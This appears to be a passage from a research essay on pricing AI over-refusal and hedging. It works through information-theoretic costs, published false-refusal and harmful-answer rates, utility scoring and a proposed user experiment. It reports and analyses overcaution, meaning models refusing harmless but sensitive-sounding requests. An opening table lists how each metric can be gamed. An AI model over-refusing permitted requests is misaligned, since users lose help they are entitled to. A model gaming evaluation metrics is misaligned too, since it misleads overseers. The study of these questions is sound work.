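| Refusal rate | One judge call per reply | Answer vaguely |
| Graded answer score | One judge call per reply | Open with a direct statement, then say little |
| Ratings and pairwise votes | Raters' time, or judge calls | Sound confident and write more |
| Reader test in bits | Questions with known answers, and readers | Train on the test questions |
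| Text estimators | Independent reference texts, and often access to a model's word probabilities | Rephrase towards the style of the references |
| General capability tests | Little, since the tests exist | Train on similar questions |

The reader test is the most expensive. With 400 questions, two versions of each answer, three readers per version and a minute per reading, it takes 40 hours of people's time. A company could count refusals every week and run the reader test before major releases.

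Any of these scores becomes less trustworthy once a developer trains a model to improve it. *EvalSafetyGap*, a review of 373 studies, treats this as a problem for both safety scores and capability benchmarks, and argues against combining different kinds of evidence into one safety score. For hedging, that means reporting refusals, bits and false statements separately, and keeping at least one of these measures out of training.

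### Price as the slope of the frontier

The caution in the audit did not improve safety, because the questions were harmless. When a full answer carries hazardous information, an evaluator can compare the useful bits lost with the leakage prevented. The slope of the frontier F(ε) is the price, meaning the number of useful bits users lose for each bit of leakage prevented by tightening the cap slightly.

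In the bleach example with even odds, the full answer conveys 1 useful bit and leaks half a bit. The frontier is a straight line, so the price is 2 useful bits per leaked bit prevented at every cap. In general, the price rises or stays the same as the cap gets stricter, because the frontier never curves upwards. When only 20% of products contain bleach, the average price is 2.0 for tightening the policy from no cap to 0.1 bits and 2.5 for tightening it from 0.1 bits to zero.

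The price also differs by topic, because some useful facts are much stronger evidence about a hazard than others. The table keeps the even odds and changes only how often the useful fact matches the hazardous one.

| How often the two facts match | Bits that the full answer leaks | Useful bits given up per bit prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 99% | 0.92 | 1.1 |
| 89% | 0.50 | 2.0 |
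| 75% | 0.19 | 5.3 |
| 60% | 0.03 | 34 |

If the useful fact is the hazardous fact, each bit withheld prevents one bit of leakage. If the two match only 60%, a policy that refuses to discuss the subject withholds 34 useful bits for each bit of leakage it prevents. So when a model is cautious about everything loosely related to a danger, most of its caution removes a lot of useful information for little protection.

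Asoodeh and colleagues show that if the full answer has more possible values than the hazardous variable, part of the answer can always be disclosed without revealing anything about that variable. For example, an answer that names one of four dosing gaps has such a part when the hazardous fact is a yes or no, though it may not be the part the user needs.

These prices can be calculated only after someone chooses the hazardous variable, S. If S is the daily maximum on a paracetamol packet, withholding that number has a price of 1. If S is the amount that causes lasting harm, the price is higher because the packet's limit is only a rough guide to that amount. If S is unrelated to the answer, withholding the answer prevents nothing, and the price is undefined because calculating it would mean dividing by zero. Two companies with identical models could report different prices because they chose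 different hazards in their policies.

The slope is also the price for a model that hedges as well as possible. The price is usually higher for a real model, because part of its information loss is avoidable.

### Published comparisons of false refusals and harmful answers

Some researchers have weighed the two errors directly, without measuring bits. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that attaching a blank image to a written request, which added no information, made three of four commercial models much more cautious. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from refusing 12% of harmless requests that sound sensitive to refusing 63%, and its rate of harmful answers to unsafe requests fell from 18% to zero.

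Let Δ_b be the rise in refusals of harmless requests, Δ_h the fall in harmful answers, and π the share of requests that are harmful. The extra caution pays for itself only if one harmful answer is worse than one false refusal by a factor of at least

k* = [(1 − π)/π] × (Δ_b/Δ_h).

| Model | Δ_b, points | Δ_h, points | k* if 10% of requests are harmful | k* if 1% are | k* if 0.1% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
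| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51 | 18 | 26 | 280 | 2,800 |
| GPT-4o mini | 34 | 5 | 61 | 670 | 6,800 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 23 | 6 | 34 | 380 | 3,800 |

Zhang and colleagues publish these figures as a sensitivity check but decline to turn the result into a single exchange rate. The ratio depends on very few prevented answers. GPT-4o mini had five in 100, which is compatible with a true rate from 1.6 to 11.3 in 100. That uncertainty alone would put the ratio of 6.8 between 3 and 21.

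The right-hand columns probably make the caution look worse than it was, because they apply the rise in refusals to all harmless requests when it occurred mainly on sensitive-sounding ones. Claude's refusal rate on neutral requests stayed at 2%. If 1% of all requests are harmless but sensitive-sounding and 0.1% are harmful, Claude's break-even factor is about 28 rather than 2,800.

Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, give every error its own cost. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points, and a needless refusal loses C points. L varies by question and C is the same for all. If p is the chance that the model's answer is right, answering is the better choice when

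p ≥ (L − C)/(1 + L).

If the penalty is 2 for a needless refusal and 20 for an error, the model should answer only if it is at least 86% sure. Raising the refusal penalty to 10 lowers the threshold to 48%.

Lei and colleagues scored 20 models on 15,000 questions, half of which had no definite answer and called for a refusal. GPT-5.6 Sol got 75% of the answerable questions right and Gemini 3.5 Flash got 61%. Gemini still scored higher on overall utility (0.82 against 0.73, on a scale from 0 to 1), largely because it declined 90% of the unanswerable questions, while GPT declined 62%. The ranking of models hardly changed for values of C between 0.5 and 4, but it changed substantially at 16 and above, in favour of models that attempt more questions. The refusals in this benchmark concern missing or contradictory information, not danger, so its scores don't measure safety hedging.

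The same scoring works for the audit if it is applied to readers' choices. With a penalty of L for a wrong choice and C for a refusal, policy A averages 0.9 × (0.97 − 0.03L) − 0.1C, and policy B averages 0.7 − 0.3L. A is better unless C exceeds 1.73 + 2.73L. If the penalty for a wrong choice is 1 point, the penalty for a refusal would have to be about 4.5 points before the company should prefer B. A refusal might be that harmful to someone who needs an answer in an emergency and has nowhere else to look.

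### Weighting by traffic, stakes and who loses

An average over test prompts is a poor estimate of the loss to a chatbot's users. For a better estimate, the evaluator can measure the loss separately for each topic, then multiply it by the topic's share of real requests and by a weight for how much is at stake.

| Topic | Share of requests | Bits lost per request | Stakes weight | Share of loss, by traffic | Share of loss, by traffic and stakes |
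|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 90% | 0.01 | 1 | 20% | 4% |
| Health | 8% | 0.20 | 10 | 36% | 70% |
| Computer security | 2% | 1.00 | 3 | 44% | 26% |

A benchmark that counted the three topics equally would give an average loss of 0.40 bits, while weighting them by traffic gives 0.045 bits. Security accounts for the largest share of the lost bits, but health becomes the bigger problem when losses are weighted by their stakes.

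The stakes weights are the weakest part of the calculation. Lei and colleagues had language models pick, from four questions at a time, the one where failure would matter most and the one where it would matter least. The resulting ranking had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the judgments of 25 people. That is good enough to separate questions about homework from questions about medication, but it doesn't show that one error is ten times as bad as another.

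Usage logs can help show which users bear the loss. A model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers nearly identical prompts, and Kireyev's method compares what users do next in each case. Labelling the replies costs about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations. For 7 of the 13 combinations of model and user group that Kireyev could measure precisely, a refusal lowered the chance that the user would send another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. With the same version of GPT-4o, the chance fell by 7.6 points among general users and by 2.9 points in conversations chosen for riskier content.

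Comparing the models without adjusting for what users had asked would have been badly wrong for some of them. Users of Koala-13B, an early open model, were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal, but Kireyev's adjustment for their requests reduced the difference to 3 points. Continuing the conversation is also an imperfect sign of usefulness, because someone who gets a complete answer may have no reason to write again.

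An average can also obscure how the loss is distributed among users. Policy A leaves one user in ten with nothing, but that user knows it and can look elsewhere, whereas Policy B takes 1.1 bits from everybody, and many may not notice. The people who lose useful information are mostly not the people a leakage limit protects, so subtracting one total from the other relies on an unstated judgment about fairness.

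#### No fixed rate from bits to money or welfare

In the audit, hedging a full answer removes 1.1 bits of information. Someone who wins a dollar for each correct choice loses 27 cents on average. A gambler who reinvests everything at fair odds, as in Kelly's example, loses 1.1 doublings of their money per bet. Someone who would have made the same choice anyway loses nothing.

*Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) recounts that economists have found complete rankings of information sources only by restricting the decisions involved, for instance to investments. Ranking people by how much they need information is just as hard. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) shows that one person values every possible piece of information at least as much as another person does only if the first in effect faces the second's decision plus a further one.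 A parent choosing doses for both themselves and a child meets that condition relative to someone choosing only the same adult dose. Most pairs of users don't meet it, so a single stakes weight per person will be wrong for some answers.

An evaluator who knows what decision the information is for doesn't have to measure it in bits. According to *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026), the statistician Morris DeGroot extended entropy and mutual information to arbitrary loss functions, so the evaluator can replace log loss with the actual losses from a wrong dose. The result is then in the same units as those losses.

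Even then, someone has to decide what users were entitled to. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) defines harm as falling below a default and benefit as rising above one, and argues that the two defaults can differ. If the default for a chatbot is general advice, a refusal harms the user and a full answer benefits them, but if the default is no answer, a refusal does no harm.

### An experiment to test whether bits predict help

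Nobody appears to have checked whether measurements in bits predict how much hedged answers help people. Related work gives some reason to doubt that they do, because the information estimates Xu and colleagues tested in 2026 agreed less closely with human ratings than language-model judges did.

A suitable experiment could use 300 requests, half of them ordinary and half harmless but sensitive-sounding. Four models would answer each request twice, once normally and once with an instruction to be cautious, giving 2,400 replies. The models should write the replies themselves. If the researchers wrote mostly vague answers and few refusals, the refusal label would have almost nothing to predict, and the experiment's design would make bits the better measure.

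Three groups of people would take part:

- One group answers three multiple-choice questions per request without seeing any reply. Their probabilities give the starting point.
- Five readers per reply answer the same questions after reading it. Their log scores, minus the starting scores, give its value in bits.
- Five raters per reply, who never see the questions, play someone with a specific need. They rate the reply's helpfulness from 0 to 100, read a correct account that experts have prepared, and rate it again.

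The second rating should be the main outcome, because people can be satisfied with a hallucination until they learn the truth. The wide scale also matters, because in *Information Estimation with Discrete Diffusion* (2026), several human ratings of summaries bunched at the top of a five-point scale while the estimated information kept rising. If each reading or rating takes a minute, the second group would need about 200 hours and the third, which rates every reply twice, would need about 400.

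The analysis would subtract each request's average rating, so that easy requests don't create a correlation. It would then predict the ratings from the refusal label, bits, and the 0-to-100 answer score separately, and from all three plus reply length. It should test each prediction on requests left out of the fitting, with confidence intervals that treat the request as the unit. With 300 independent requests, a correlation has a standard error of at most about 0.06, so the experiment could detect a moderate advantage but not a tiny one.

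The researchers should set the standard for success beforehand. A reasonable standard is that bits explain at least 5 percentage points more of the variation in ratings than the refusal label does, and also predict ratings among answered requests. The result would count against the method if the whole confidence interval for the advantage fell below 5 points, or if bits predicted nothing among answered requests. An interval that included 5 points would be inconclusive.

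The 0-to-100 answer score is a tougher comparison for bits. If it predicted ratings as well as bits did, developers would have little reason to pay for the reader test, except to catch false answers. A smaller trial could check whether the reader test has that advantage by repeating the earlier comparison between answers with a key fact changed and answers with it deleted.
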